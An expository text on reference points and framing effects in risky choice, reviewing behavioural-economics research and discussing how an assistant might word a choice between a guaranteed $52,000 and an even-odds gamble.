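Field evidence that people use reference points other than the status quo is stronger than field evidence about which ones they use. In a 2017 paper, Eric Allen, Patricia Dechow, Devin Pope and George Wu examined nearly 10 million marathon finishing times and found that many more runners finished just before round times, such as four hours, than just after them. Four hours is not a runner's status quo, so the pattern suggests that runners use goals as reference points. However, someone who aims for four hours will often expect to finish close to it, and friends may be more impressed by 3:59 than by 4:01, so the finishing times cannot fully separate the effect of goals from the effects of expectations and of wanting to impress others.

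Kőszegi and Rabin cite similar evidence from the game show *Deal or No Deal*, where contestants repeatedly choose between a guaranteed offer and a suitcase holding an unknown prize. Contestants turned down better offers after several rounds of bad news, which may have been because they still measured the offers against their earlier, higher expectations. The result is also consistent with a reference point set by a past peak that people are slow to forget.

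A person may also use more than one reference point. Ericson and Fuster review the tendency to value things more because one owns them, and conclude that the theory of loss aversion may need several reference points at once. Someone with a balance of $50,000 and a goal of $58,000 might see $52,000 as both a gain over the balance and a shortfall from the goal.

### Why choices alone may not reveal it

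An assistant that knows what someone chose cannot simply work backwards to their reference point. In the savings case, with a linear value function, a person prefers the safe option if λ is above a threshold that depends on the reference point r, in thousands of dollars:

- (r − 44) ÷ (r − 46), if r is above 46 and no higher than 52
- (60 − r) ÷ (58 − r), if r is between 52 and 58

The threshold for λ is 1.5 at reference points of both $50,000 and $54,000. Someone who takes the safe option could have a reference point of $50,000 and a λ of 2, $52,000 and a λ of 1.4, or $57,000 and a λ of 3.5. Someone who gambles could have a reference point of $50,000 and a λ of 1.2, or $60,000 and a λ of 2.

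A more precise answer doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the assistant lowers the safe sum until, at $51,000, the person cannot decide between it and the gamble. That fits a reference point of $50,000 with a λ of 2 and a reference point of $48,000 with a λ of 3 equally well. Diminishing sensitivity and probability weighting would add more combinations that fit.

Observing more choices helps if the options differ in ways that separate the possible reference-point rules. Baillon and colleagues gave each person 70 choices selected for this purpose, but still could not assign 32 of the 139 people to any rule with a probability of at least 50%. An assistant rarely sees that many comparable decisions from one user. *Probe* (Li and Zhao, 2023) describes a system that learns from shoppers' past purchases, but the system assumes from the start that the reference point is the price a shopper expects.

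### Questions an assistant can ask

People's choices reveal little about their reference points, so an assistant has to rely partly on what they say. The questions below follow from the theories, and a designer should test them before depending on the answers.

| Question | What the answer suggests | How the question can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| "How do you see your position at the moment?" | The status quo, if the person starts from the current balance | It draws attention to the present |
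| "Before this came up, how much did you expect to have?" | An expectation | People may adjust their memory once they know the options |
| "Is the money for anything in particular, and how much does that need?" | A goal | Someone without a target may make one up |
| "What result would disappoint you, and what would you be pleased with?" | A single reference point if the two answers meet, or several if they are far apart | Asking only about disappointment encourages people to think of losses |
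| "How would you explain these two options to a friend?" | The guaranteed sum, if the person measures the gamble against it | People may repeat the assistant's own wording |

The assistant should start with what the user has said. A user who says "I've got 50 and I need 58 for a deposit" has already given a status quo and a goal, and asking about the goal again would only make it more prominent. The assistant should be especially careful about raising past peaks and other people's savings. If a person had forgotten that their account once held $62,000, asking about it gives them a new reference point.

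If the assistant needs to ask, it should do so before it states the options and without suggesting a figure. It should ask "What were you hoping for?" rather than "Were you hoping for $60,000?", because naming a figure gives the user a reference point. The assistant can only ask the user to explain the options after stating them, so the answer is better evidence of how the user sees them now than of what the user thought before.

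Even a neutral request for a number can change the reference point an assistant is trying to find. Baillon and colleagues describe an experiment by Hershey and Schoemaker in which people stated the probability of winning that would make a gamble as good as a certain sum. People took the certain sum as their reference point and saw the gamble's outcomes as gains or losses from it. In a later medical study, people thought aloud while choosing between a certain length of life and a gamble, and they most often talked about the years they could gain or lose compared with the certain option. If an assistant asks "Would you take $51,000 instead of the gamble?", the user may start to use $51,000 as the reference point.

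Kőszegi and Rabin note that if expectations set the reference point, what people say an item is worth to them depends on how likely they thought they were to get it. The same person can therefore give different answers to two well-designed valuation questions, and neither answer has to be a mistake.

People may also report different expectations depending on when they are asked. In an experiment described in *Optimistic versus Pessimistic* (Chen, 2013), students forecast their exam scores a month before the exam and again several times while waiting for the results. Their forecasts went from optimistic to pessimistic as the results drew nearer, although they had learned nothing new about their scores. People may lower their forecasts to protect themselves from disappointment. An assistant should therefore ask what the person expected and when, and should not assume that a recent cautious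 forecast has replaced an earlier hopeful one as the reference point.

The assistant doesn't always need an exact figure. For someone with a λ of 2, the prediction is the same whether they measure from $50,000 or $52,000, but it would change if they measured from $60,000. If the conversation suggests both $50,000 and $60,000, asking one more question may be worthwhile. If the answers still conflict, the assistant should keep both possibilities open, since the person may be using both.

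A designer can test a question the same way as a frame, by asking it of a random half of users before they decide. If asking about hopes moves people towards the gamble, the question may have reminded them of something they care about or given them a target they didn't have. To find out which, the designer could ask some users about their hopes a few days earlier, before they know about the decision, and compare their answers with those of users asked after seeing the options.

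## Whether people have a preference that does not depend on the frame

Once an assistant knows a person's reference point, it can describe the options to match. Its designer may still want to know what the person would choose whatever the wording. That choice would express a frame-neutral preference, one that would be the same under every accurate description. A short argument concludes that nobody can observe such a preference:

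1. People's choices reverse between accurate descriptions of the same options.
2. Every description has some frame.
3. No frame is privileged, so a choice made under one is no better as evidence than a choice made under another.
4. Therefore no choice reveals a frame-neutral preference.

Every description seems to have a frame. Even a bare list of totals leaves readers to supply a reference point, and a sentence that gives both parts of an outcome must put one first. But a frame does not always change people's choices. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) recount in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that the framing effect disappeared when Anton Kühberger rewrote the safe programme in the disease problem to mention both the 200 people saved and the 400 not saved.

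Whether one frame is more correct than the others depends on the choice. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug. Students who chose between the mug and various sums of money valued it at a median of $3.12, while those who received the mug first and could then sell it back wanted $7.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but we can't infer from that which figure is wrong. But if two energy suppliers sell the same electricity at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive one has made a mistake. The savings case is more like the mug, because neither option is better in every outcome.

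### Preferences that people construct when asked

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave a reason to doubt that people have a frame-neutral preference, even one that no choice reveals. In experiments they published in 1971, people often chose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. One explanation is that people focus more on the size of the prize when setting a price and more on the chance of winning when choosing. Slovic later argued that in such cases people often have no stored preference and construct one when asked, using whatever the question makes prominent. On this view, users construct their preferences partly from the assistant's description of the options.

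People don't construct preferences from nothing, however. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that many preferences are incomplete. For example, a person may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 without having an exact price in mind. That person would gladly pay $5 and refuse to pay $30, so the wording could reasonably make a difference only at prices between $10 and $20.

The savings case has a similar range. For someone with a linear value function and λ = 2, a guaranteed sum above $53,000 beats the gamble from every reference point, and a guaranteed sum below about $50,700 loses to it from every reference point. The frame affects the choice only between those two sums, which is where the $52,000 happens to lie. The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong, because the same person can have a frame-neutral preference about some pairs of options and not others. (Formal rules for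 ranking options despite reversals build on this.)

An incomplete preference is different from indifference. Suppose someone takes the $52,000 under one description and the gamble under another. If they were exactly indifferent, adding $100 to the safe option would make them take it both times. If their choice still changes with the description, either they have no definite preference between the two options or one of the descriptions is leading them away from it, and this test can't distinguish between those explanations.

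### The criticism of the inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging people towards better choices, judge choices against the decision someone would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

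Infante and colleagues object that this view treats each person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell and uses psychology only to explain errors. Nobody has shown that human reasoning, without its errors, would produce complete and consistent preferences.

Their main example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit at a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's tastes and feelings but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much Joe would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be, but these facts may not settle which matters more. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front, as Joe does. Requiring a rational agent to always have a preference would force SuperReasoner to make one up, and there is little reason to call the result Joe's true preference.

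The same is true of savings. Perfect arithmetic doesn't tell a person how much risk an extra $1,000 on average is worth.

Reflection can make choices consistent, but it may not show which choice was wrong. The statistician Leonard Savage preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. These two preferences violated his theory of rational choice. He then redescribed all the gambles as draws from 100 numbered lottery tickets, saw that 89 of the tickets made no difference to either choice, and reversed his second preference. Savage thought he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he had put the question a third way and trusted that answer more.

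*The econ within or the econ above* defends preference purification, arguing that it needs no inner agent if rationality means that a person's attitudes fit together, rather than that the person reasons in a certain way. This avoids the odd psychology, but someone who reverses in the savings case could become consistent either by always taking the $52,000 or by always gambling, and consistency alone favours neither. A designer who says that a frame brings out what users really want therefore needs other evidence, such as what users say about their goals.

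### People who do not reverse

The argument also assumes that people reverse their choices when the frame changes, but many don't. McKenzie and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment in which the same participants read both versions of a slightly modified disease problem. Among the 53% who correctly answered a fairly hard comprehension question, 71% chose the safe programme under the gain frame and 55% under the loss frame, but only about 20% reversed their choice. Reading both versions in a row may have encouraged people to be consistent. Even so, a framing gap between groups can occur even if most individuals would choose the same option under both frames.

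A person who chooses consistently under every frame tested may still choose differently under another. In the savings case, the person with λ = 2 would make the same choice with the $46,000 and $60,000 sentences but switch with the $50,000 sentence.

People who reverse their choice when the frame changes don't all regard it as a mistake. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that people who gave conflicting answers were puzzled and wanted to be consistent, but they reported no figures. In 1993, Deborah Frisch asked people who had reversed whether they should have treated the two versions alike. In one experiment 69% said yes, but in another only 47% did. McKenzie and colleagues asked participants to rate how reasonable it was to answer the two versions differently, from −3 to 3. Those who had reversed gave an average of 1.3 and the rest 0.1, and reading arguments on both sides barely changed either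 average. McKenzie and colleagues note that researchers using a different approach have found rather different results.

### Information in a speaker's choice of words

Some reversals may be sensible because two accurate descriptions can tell the listener different things. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast this explanation with the usual one for attribute framing, which is that people prefer "75% lean" beef to "25% fat" beef because "lean" has more pleasant associations. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson proposed in 2003 that listeners also learn something from which description the speaker chooses. They found that people were more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it had been full. Other participants, who heard only the description, tended to infer correctly whether the glass had been full.

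Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, set out the logic. Let C be some relevant fact, and let "A" and "B" be two equivalent descriptions. If speakers are more likely to say "A" when C is true than when it is false, then hearing "A" makes C more probable than hearing "B" does:

- If P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C), then P(C | "A") > P(C | "B").

They tested the speaker's half of this with dice. Participants rolled a die six times and then described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had a die with five black sides and one white one. When black had come up three times, 83% of participants whose die had one black side reported the number of black results, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. Participants tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they would expect.

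A listener can use these figures to infer how many black sides the die has. Suppose the listener knows that three of the six rolls came up black, and thinks the die is equally likely to have one black side or five. If the speaker reports the black results, the probability of one black side rises from 50% to 0.83 ÷ (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If the speaker reports the white results, the probability falls to about 21%.

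Listeners respond to such cues, apparently without thinking. Sher and McKenzie asked people to pour half the water from a full cup into an empty one, then to put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on part of the table. Those asked for a half-empty cup more often chose the one that had been full. Afterwards, the participants had no idea what the experiment was about.

Wording can also convey a speaker's opinion. Participants who read about an outstanding research team were more likely to describe its record in terms of its successes than participants who read about a hopeless team with the same success rate. A manager who favours a team after hearing about its successes may therefore be responding to the speaker's indirect recommendation.

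Leong (2020), in *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, reports experiments that link these inferences to framing effects. People valued a basketball player more highly if he "made 40%" of his shots than if he "missed 60%". A second group read one of the descriptions and guessed how a typical player performs. A third group read that the player made 40% and missed 60%, along with one of those guesses. This group also valued him more highly when the guess came from someone who had read "made", so the inference was enough to produce the effect without the frame. People who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to guess, showed a much smaller effect.

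All of this concerns attribute framing, and the case for risky choices is much weaker. The disease problem describes both programmes in terms of lives saved or both in terms of deaths, so to explain the framing effect, the wording would have to convey something that favours one programme over the other. Sher and McKenzie found a hint of this. They asked people which programme they preferred and then let them describe each one as they liked. Of those who preferred the safe programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But participants tended to describe the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, whereas each version of the original problem uses only one of these. McKenzie and colleagues still regard the explanation as unproven for risky choices.

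### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

David Mandel has a different explanation for the disease problem. If people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, the safe programme might save more than 200. If they take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, it might save fewer. The safe programme is then better in the gain frame than in the loss frame, so it makes sense to choose differently.

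In one of Mandel's experiments, with 228 people, the framing effect depended on whether he wrote "at least" or "exactly" before the numbers. In another, he asked 147 people how they had understood a similar problem. When the description left out half of the outcome, 64% said they had read the number as a minimum and 30% as an exact figure. He found a framing effect only among those who had read it as a minimum. But at most about 44 people across both frames had read it as exact, too few to rule out a moderate effect, and people who read numbers that way may differ from the rest in other ways.

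Data Colada, a blog about research methods, examined the claim and found that the framing effect persisted when the wording included "exactly". McKenzie and colleagues add that few people would read a sum of money in a gamble as a minimum. So the explanation may account for part of the effect in the disease problem, but it hardly applies to the savings case, where "$52,000 for certain" is hard to read as "at least $52,000".

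### Bermúdez's defence of valuing one thing in two ways

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and defends some preference reversals even when people know that both descriptions refer to the same thing. In *Frame It Again* (2020), he argues that a rational person whose values conflict should be able to look at the choice from several perspectives and value it differently from each. McKenzie and colleagues illustrate such a conflict with Sartre's student, who must either leave to fight the Nazis or stay to support his mother. He can describe staying as loyalty to his mother or as a failure to resist, and he would understand his situation less well if he saw it only one way.

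One objection is that people who value things differently under different frames can end up with less than they could have had. Kahneman and Tversky gave people two choices to make together. The first was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people took the certain gain and gambled on the loss. That combination gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way.

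McKenzie and colleagues doubt that such traps are common outside the laboratory, because people often try to make later choices consistent with earlier ones. An assistant could make the traps more common if it discussed a user's investments as gains in one conversation and their debts as losses in another.

Bermúdez's defence also hardly applies to most of the framing effects in this literature, because it concerns people who have considered several frames. A user who has read only that the safe option "falls $8,000 short" has considered one frame, which the assistant chose. Bermúdez applies the idea to self-control, fairness and cooperation rather than to problems like the disease problem.

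### When the speaker is an assistant

If reversals are reasonable because wording carries information, it matters where an assistant's wording comes from. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it may have picked up their habit of mentioning whatever is unusually common. A user who infers from "missed 60%" that most players miss fewer would then often be right, even if the model did not choose the phrase through considered judgment. The wording may also come from the user. Someone who was hoping for $60,000 could take an answer that compares outcomes to that sum as a sign that it is a realistic target, when the assistant has only repeated their hope. The wording could also come from a company's instruction to promote one of the options, or from chance.

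Even human speakers' wording is an imperfect guide. *Speakers' choice of frame based on reference point* found that irrelevant reference points also influence how people describe things, and that people almost never mention this when explaining their choice. Users know even less about what an assistant's wording reflects. If an assistant reports the dice results and randomly picks which colour to mention, its choice gives no information about the die, so the probability of one black side should stay at 50%. A listener who treats the assistant like Sher and McKenzie's participants would still raise it to 70%.

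Telling users that the wording carries no information may not reduce its effect. Leong gave 439 students the basketball problem and told half of them that a computer had picked the phrase at random. Those students still valued the player more if he "made 40%" of his shots than if he "missed 60%", and the effect was about as large as when a fellow recruiter had chosen the words. In another study, a friend described a package of ground beef whose torn label showed only the lean or only the fat percentage. The friend had little choice of words, but the framing effect did not shrink.

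In one of Leong's experiments, a repeated game in which the speaker gained when the listener did badly, speakers no longer chose their words according to the reference point, and listeners no longer responded systematically to the frames. Users might learn to discount the wording of an assistant that they know is selling something, but they have no such reason to be wary of one that seems to share their interests.

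These were attribute frames in short written scenarios, and people may respond differently to an assistant they have talked to for an hour. But if they respond in the same way, their response is reasonable under the information account only when the assistant's wording reflects something relevant. When it doesn't, they reach a false conclusion by relying on a habit that is reasonable in conversation with people.

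The designer's best remedy is to have the assistant state what users would otherwise infer. If it says that a fund beat its benchmark in seven years out of ten, it should also say how often similar funds did so. If it measures the savings options against $60,000, it should say that the figure came from the user and is the gamble's best possible outcome. Users then have less to guess from the wording, as Leong's basketball experts did.

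## Deciding which choice to respect when frames disagree

Even when an assistant states everything relevant, some users will take the safe option under one description and the gamble under another. If the assistant has to recommend an option or act on the user's behalf, it needs a rule for which of those choices to follow. Economists and decision analysts have proposed several rules, which need different data and give different answers in the savings case.

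### Ranking options only when every frame agrees

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, introduced a notation that keeps the options separate from the wording. A is the set of options, f is the frame, and c(A, f) is the option a person picks from A under f. In the savings case, A contains the $52,000 and the gamble, and f can be any of the reference points. For the person with a linear value function and λ = 2:

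- c(A, 46) = gamble
- c(A, 50) = safe
- c(A, 60) = gamble

Someone who saw these choices without the frames would know only that the person sometimes takes each option. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, enough advertising can sell a buyer any product, so a record of purchases without the advertising contains no information about what the buyer likes. An assistant should therefore record the wording as well as the choice.

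A feature counts as a frame only if it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, which can be hard to judge. "The safe option leaves you $6,000 short of $58,000" is a frame for someone who picked the target on a whim, but for someone who needs $58,000 for the deposit on a flat, it means they can't buy the flat. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest checking whether the feature would stay the same if somebody else made the choice. A red car, for example, is red whoever picks it. The deposit is also $58,000 whoever decides, so it belongs in the description of the outcomes, but the order in which the user read the options does not.

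Bernheim and Rangel then rank option x above option y if the person never chooses y, under any frame, when x is available. This leaves the savings case unranked, because the person takes each option under some frame. The rule does rank options that are further apart. For example, it ranks a certain $53,500 above the gamble, because this person takes that sum under every frame.

The ranking never forms a cycle, and it never overrules a choice made under a frame that the analyst accepts. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other ranking that never overrules such a choice leaves more pairs unranked. An assistant can use the ranking to advise against an option that a person rejects however it is worded. But people mostly want help with closer choices, which the ranking often leaves unranked.

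The analyst can get more answers by discarding choices that people made without understanding the options. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. They know which side the traffic comes from, and their mistake doesn't show that they want to be hit. In the savings case, the assistant could ask users to restate the options and discard the choices of anyone who thought the $52,000 was at risk. The result depends on which choices are discarded. Without the choice from $50,000, the gamble ranks higher, and without the choices from $46,000 and $60,000, the safe option does. A designer should therefore discard choices only with evidence of a misunderstanding, since it would be easy to discard whichever ones are inconvenient.

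Bernheim and Rangel reject two ways of settling the disagreement. The first is to ask users which description they would rather decide by. Their answer is another choice that may depend on how the assistant words the question, and asking them to choose between that answer and the original one repeats the problem. The second is to go with the majority of frames. The gamble wins under two of the three reference points above, but adding reference points of $49,000, $51,000 and $53,000 would give the safe option a majority. A rare description may also be the one people understand best.

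Even when frames agree, the choice may not be good for the person. Salant and Rubinstein describe someone who considers only the first few options that catch their attention. A ranking based on this person's choices puts one option above another only if they like it more and notice it sooner, so it depends as much on what they notice as on what they like.

### Learning from people who choose consistently

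A designer usually sees each user choose under only one frame. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show that this can be enough to estimate what the consistent choosers prefer, even though nobody can tell who they are. Suppose 70% of users take the safe option after reading the $46,000 sentence and 40% do so after reading the $60,000 sentence. The method needs four assumptions:

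- **Frame separability:** what people prefer does not depend on which sentence they read.
- **Frame exogeneity:** the people who read each sentence do not differ systematically, which random assignment ensures.
- **Consistency principle:** anyone who would pick the same option after either sentence prefers that option.
- **Frame monotonicity:** if the sentences change people's choices, they change them all in the same direction.

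The 40% who take the safe option despite the $60,000 sentence would then also take it after the $46,000 one. The 30% who gamble despite the $46,000 sentence would gamble after either. That leaves 30% who switch. In general, if s₁ and s₀ are the larger and smaller shares choosing the safe option, the share of consistent choosers who prefer it is:

- s₀ ÷ (s₀ + 1 − s₁) = 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.30), or about 57%

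With 170 people in each group, the 95% interval for that figure is about 50% to 64%, so a study of that size would barely establish a majority.

The last assumption is the easiest to doubt. A person with ρ below about 0.82 takes the safe option from $46,000 and gambles from $60,000, but a person with ρ above about 1.24, for whom each extra dollar matters more than the one before, does the opposite. If some users are like this, the 57% becomes a minimum for the consistent choosers. A designer can check for such users by splitting the data into subgroups. If the framing gap changes sign in one of them, the assumption is false.

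The consistency principle can fail when someone makes the same mistake under both frames, because comparing their choices won't reveal it. Someone who ignores both sentences and keeps measuring from $50,000 will take the safe option each time if their λ is 2. Goldin and Reck would count that as a preference for safety, but if loss aversion is a mistake, this person has made it both times.

### Extending the result to people who switch

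The 57% figure applies only to people whose choice doesn't change with the wording. If p is the share of switchers who really prefer the safe option, the share of all users who prefer it is 0.40 + 0.30p. Without further assumptions, p could be anything from 0 to 1, so between 40% and 70% of users prefer the safe option. They are a majority if more than a third of the switchers prefer it. Without assuming frame monotonicity, the range widens to between 10% and 100%.

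To narrow the range, the designer has to know how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to wording. The simplest assumption is that the two are unrelated, in which case the 57% figure applies to the whole population. A weaker assumption is that they are unrelated among people with the same observable characteristics. Suppose half of the users have invested before, and 50% of them choose the safe option under one sentence and 40% under the other. Among the half who have not invested, the shares are 90% and 40%. The overall shares are still 70% and 40%, but among consistent choosers, 44% of the experienced users prefer the safe option, compared with 80% of the inexperienced. Applying each figure to its whole group gives 62% for the population. The estimate rises because most of the switchers are inexperienced.

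Another way is to change how sensitive people are to the wording without changing what they want. Goldin and Reck suggest varying time pressure or having people memorise a number. Suppose that giving users more time moves the shares choosing the safe option under the two wordings from 70% and 40% to 60% and 45%. The share who always choose safe has risen by 5 points and the share who always gamble by 10, so a third of the people who became consistent prefer the safe option. The possible share of all users who prefer it narrows to between 45% and 60%. Pilli and Nallur's use of easy and hard questions is a similar manipulation, but their groups were too small to establish that it changed people's sensitivity.

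Goldin and Reck tried their method on an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan by default in 1998. When employees had to opt in, 49.1% took part, and when they had to opt out, 85.9% did. So 63.2% of employees were consistent, meaning they would make the same choice under either default, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. These employees were not typical, since groups with more consistent employees also had more who preferred to enrol. Matching employees by pay, age, sex and race lowered the estimated share of the whole workforce who preferred to enrol to 75.0%. A model in which employees override the default only when they have enough at stake lowered it to 69.2%. Both estimates are still clear majorities, so the company could reasonably have kept automatic enrolment based on them.

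This makes the method useful for setting policies for many users, such as which option an assistant should recommend to people who give it no other information. But it needs a randomized experiment, and it can't identify an individual user's preference. Someone who took the safe option after the $46,000 sentence could be one of the 40% who always take it or one of the 30% who switch.

### Estimating loss aversion and removing it

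An assistant advising one person could instead try to correct that person's answers. Decision analysts use expected utility theory to work out the best decision, and they traditionally also assume that people follow the theory when they answer questions about their utilities. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, treat this assumption as a problem. They keep expected utility for the advice but use prospect theory to interpret the answers.

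Suppose a person with a linear value function and λ = 2 says that $51,000 for certain would be as good as the savings gamble. On a scale from 0 for $46,000 to 1 for $60,000, expected utility theory puts the utility of $51,000 at 0.5. The assistant could also ask what chance of winning would make the gamble as good as $51,000. The person may then start measuring from $51,000 and say 53%, which implies a utility of 0.53. Both answers make $52,000 for certain look better than an even chance of $46,000 or $60,000.

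When the assistant removes loss aversion from the answers, both give $51,000 a utility of 0.36, since it is 36% of the way from $46,000 to $60,000. The $52,000 then has a utility of 0.43, compared with 0.5 for the gamble, so the corrected advice is to gamble.

In an experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues found that their correction removed the discrepancies between these two ways of asking. This is good evidence that the correction describes how people answer, but weaker evidence about what people should do, because a correction can make two methods agree even if it removes something people care about.

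The advice also depends heavily on the estimate of λ. If the person who names $51,000 measures from $50,000 but has a λ of 1.2, loss aversion explains only part of the answer, and curvature explains the rest (ρ of about 0.72). Removing the loss aversion and keeping the curvature makes the safe option worth 1.65 and the gamble 1.27, so the corrected advice is to take the safe option. Since λ varies so much between people, an assistant that used an average value for everyone would often give the wrong advice.

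Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend using corrected utilities when an analyst can't correct the biases in an interactive session. An assistant can usually hold such a session. It can tell the user that their two answers conflict and ask which one they want to keep. Corrected utilities are more useful when the assistant can't ask the user, for example when it has to act on a questionnaire they filled in last year.

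### Whether a felt loss counts

Removing loss aversion makes sense only if it is a mistake. Someone who ends up with $46,000 may feel the missing $4,000 for months, and an adviser who ignores that has left out part of the outcome. In *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, Reck and Seibold (2026) divide the effects of moving a reference point into behavioural effects, which occur because people choose differently, and direct effects, which occur because people value the same outcome differently. In their analysis, which of these effects matter for welfare depends on whether reference dependence is a bias.

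The table applies this to the savings case, in thousands of dollars with λ = 2.

| Reference point | Choice | Average money | Value of the choice, counting only gains and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | Gamble | 53 | 7 |
| 50 | Safe | 52 | 2 |
| 60 | Gamble | 53 | −14 |

If reference dependence is a bias, only the money matters. The gamble is then the better choice, and moving the reference point from $50,000 to $60,000 helps the person because it leads them to gamble. If feelings of gain and loss are part of welfare, the same move harms the person because it turns a small gain into a large shortfall. With the reference point at $50,000, the safe option is better if only those feelings count. If money and feelings count equally, the options tie at 54, with the safe option scoring 52 for money and 2 for feelings, and the gamble scoring 53 and 1.

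Measuring from $46,000 is better than measuring from $50,000 on either view. *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence* (2022), an earlier draft of the paper, similarly reports that lowering reference points robustly improves welfare in a simple model of loss aversion. But in the savings case, lowering the reference point from $60,000 to $50,000 costs the person $1,000 on average if reference dependence is a bias. In their study of German workers' retirement decisions, Reck and Seibold find that small increases in the normal retirement age, which serves as a reference point, improve welfare. Whether raising or lowering a reference point improves welfare depends on the form of the gains and losses.

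The reference point of $46,000 also keeps its advantage only if the person still measures from it after the result arrives. If they have gone back to $50,000 by then, the gamble they chose is worth 1 to them, and the safe option would have been worth 2. A sentence that changes the reference point only during the decision can therefore lead people to a choice they later like less. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* makes a related objection to the approaches of Bernheim and Rangel and of Rubinstein and Salant, arguing that frames themselves matter for welfare, even when the person cannot control them at the moment of choice.

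Choices can't reveal whether a felt loss should count, so the designer has to make that judgement or leave it to the user. An assistant could ask, "If you ended up with $46,000, would it still bother you a year from now?" A yes is a reason to include the loss, while a user who expects to get used to it soon has a reason to look mainly at the money. People may predict their feelings badly, but their answers at least bear on whether the loss should count. When the user can't say, the designer can still see from Reck and Seibold's approach that the recommendation depends on a value judgement.

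### Protecting opportunity

Robert Sugden gave up the search for the right preference. In *The opportunity criterion* (Sugden, 2004), he proposed a version of consumer sovereignty that doesn't require people's preferences to be coherent. It rests on the idea that opportunity and responsibility have moral value. According to *Taking psychology seriously*, he holds in his later book *The Community of Advantage* that having more opportunity is in each person's interest whether or not their decisions reveal well-ordered preferences.

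On this view, it isn't a problem that someone takes the $52,000 on Monday but would have gambled on Tuesday, because they should be able to do either. The assistant should make sure the user knows about both options and should not remove one because it judges the other to be better. If the money can be divided, the assistant should mention that too. Putting half into each option would give an even chance of $56,000 or $49,000, which neither original option offers.

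An assistant that only informs can follow this guidance without estimating λ or the person's reference point. The guidance is much less helpful when an assistant has to recommend one option or act while the user is away. It can't rank two sets of options when each contains something the other lacks. It also doesn't settle whether to use the $46,000 or the $60,000 sentence, because both leave the user free to take either option, even though they may lead to opposite choices.

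Van Emmerick and Dold, in *Opportunity, not Welfare*, want law and economics to adopt a version of the criterion because people's preferences vary across legal arrangements. *Taking psychology seriously* calls the criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient, because it makes too little use of what psychologists know. For an assistant, the criterion's weak point is attention, because a user gains little from being free to take an option they have barely noticed.

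### The rules compared

The verdicts below are for the person with λ = 2 and a linear value function, except in the second row, which uses the shares of 70% and 40%.

| Rule | Data needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available (Bernheim and Rangel) | One person's choices under every relevant frame | Unranked |
| Use the consistent choosers (Goldin and Reck) | Choices of two groups who read randomly assigned frames | 57% of consistent choosers prefer safe, as do between 40% and 70% of all users |
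| Estimate loss aversion and remove it (Bleichrodt and colleagues) | The person's λ, reference point and answers to valuation questions | Gamble |
| Decide whether reference dependence is a bias (Reck and Seibold) | The person's λ and lasting reference point, and a judgement about whether felt losses count | Gamble if it is a bias; from $50,000, safe if only gains and losses count, and a tie if money counts equally |
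| Protect opportunity (Sugden) | A full list of the available options | Keep both available, with no recommendation |

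## Choosing a default frame for risky options

An assistant has to describe the options before the user chooses, so it needs a default frame, the description it uses unless the user asks for another. The rules for settling disagreements between frames help little here because most of them need choices that people have already made under some description. The table gives six candidate defaults, worded for the savings case.

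| Candidate | What the assistant would say |
|---|---|
| Final balances | "With the safe option you will have $52,000. With the gamble you will have $60,000 or $46,000, at even odds." |
| Change from current holdings | "You have $50,000 now. The safe option adds $2,000, and the gamble adds $10,000 or costs you $4,000, at even odds." |
| Distance from a stated goal | "You said you need $58,000 for the deposit. The safe option leaves you $6,000 short, and the gamble leaves you with $2,000 to spare or $12,000 short, at even odds." |
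| Dual framing | "The safe option gives you $6,000 more than the gamble's worst result and $8,000 less than its best. The gamble has a 50% chance of giving you $8,000 more than the safe option and a 50% chance of giving you $6,000 less." |
| Asking first | "Before I set out the options, is there anything you would compare the result with? It's fine if there isn't." |
| Several frames | "Counting from your $50,000, the safe option adds $2,000, and the gamble adds $10,000 or costs you $4,000, at even odds. Counting from the $60,000 maximum, the safe option falls $8,000 short, and the gamble gets you there or falls $14,000 short. Would you choose the same option both times?" |

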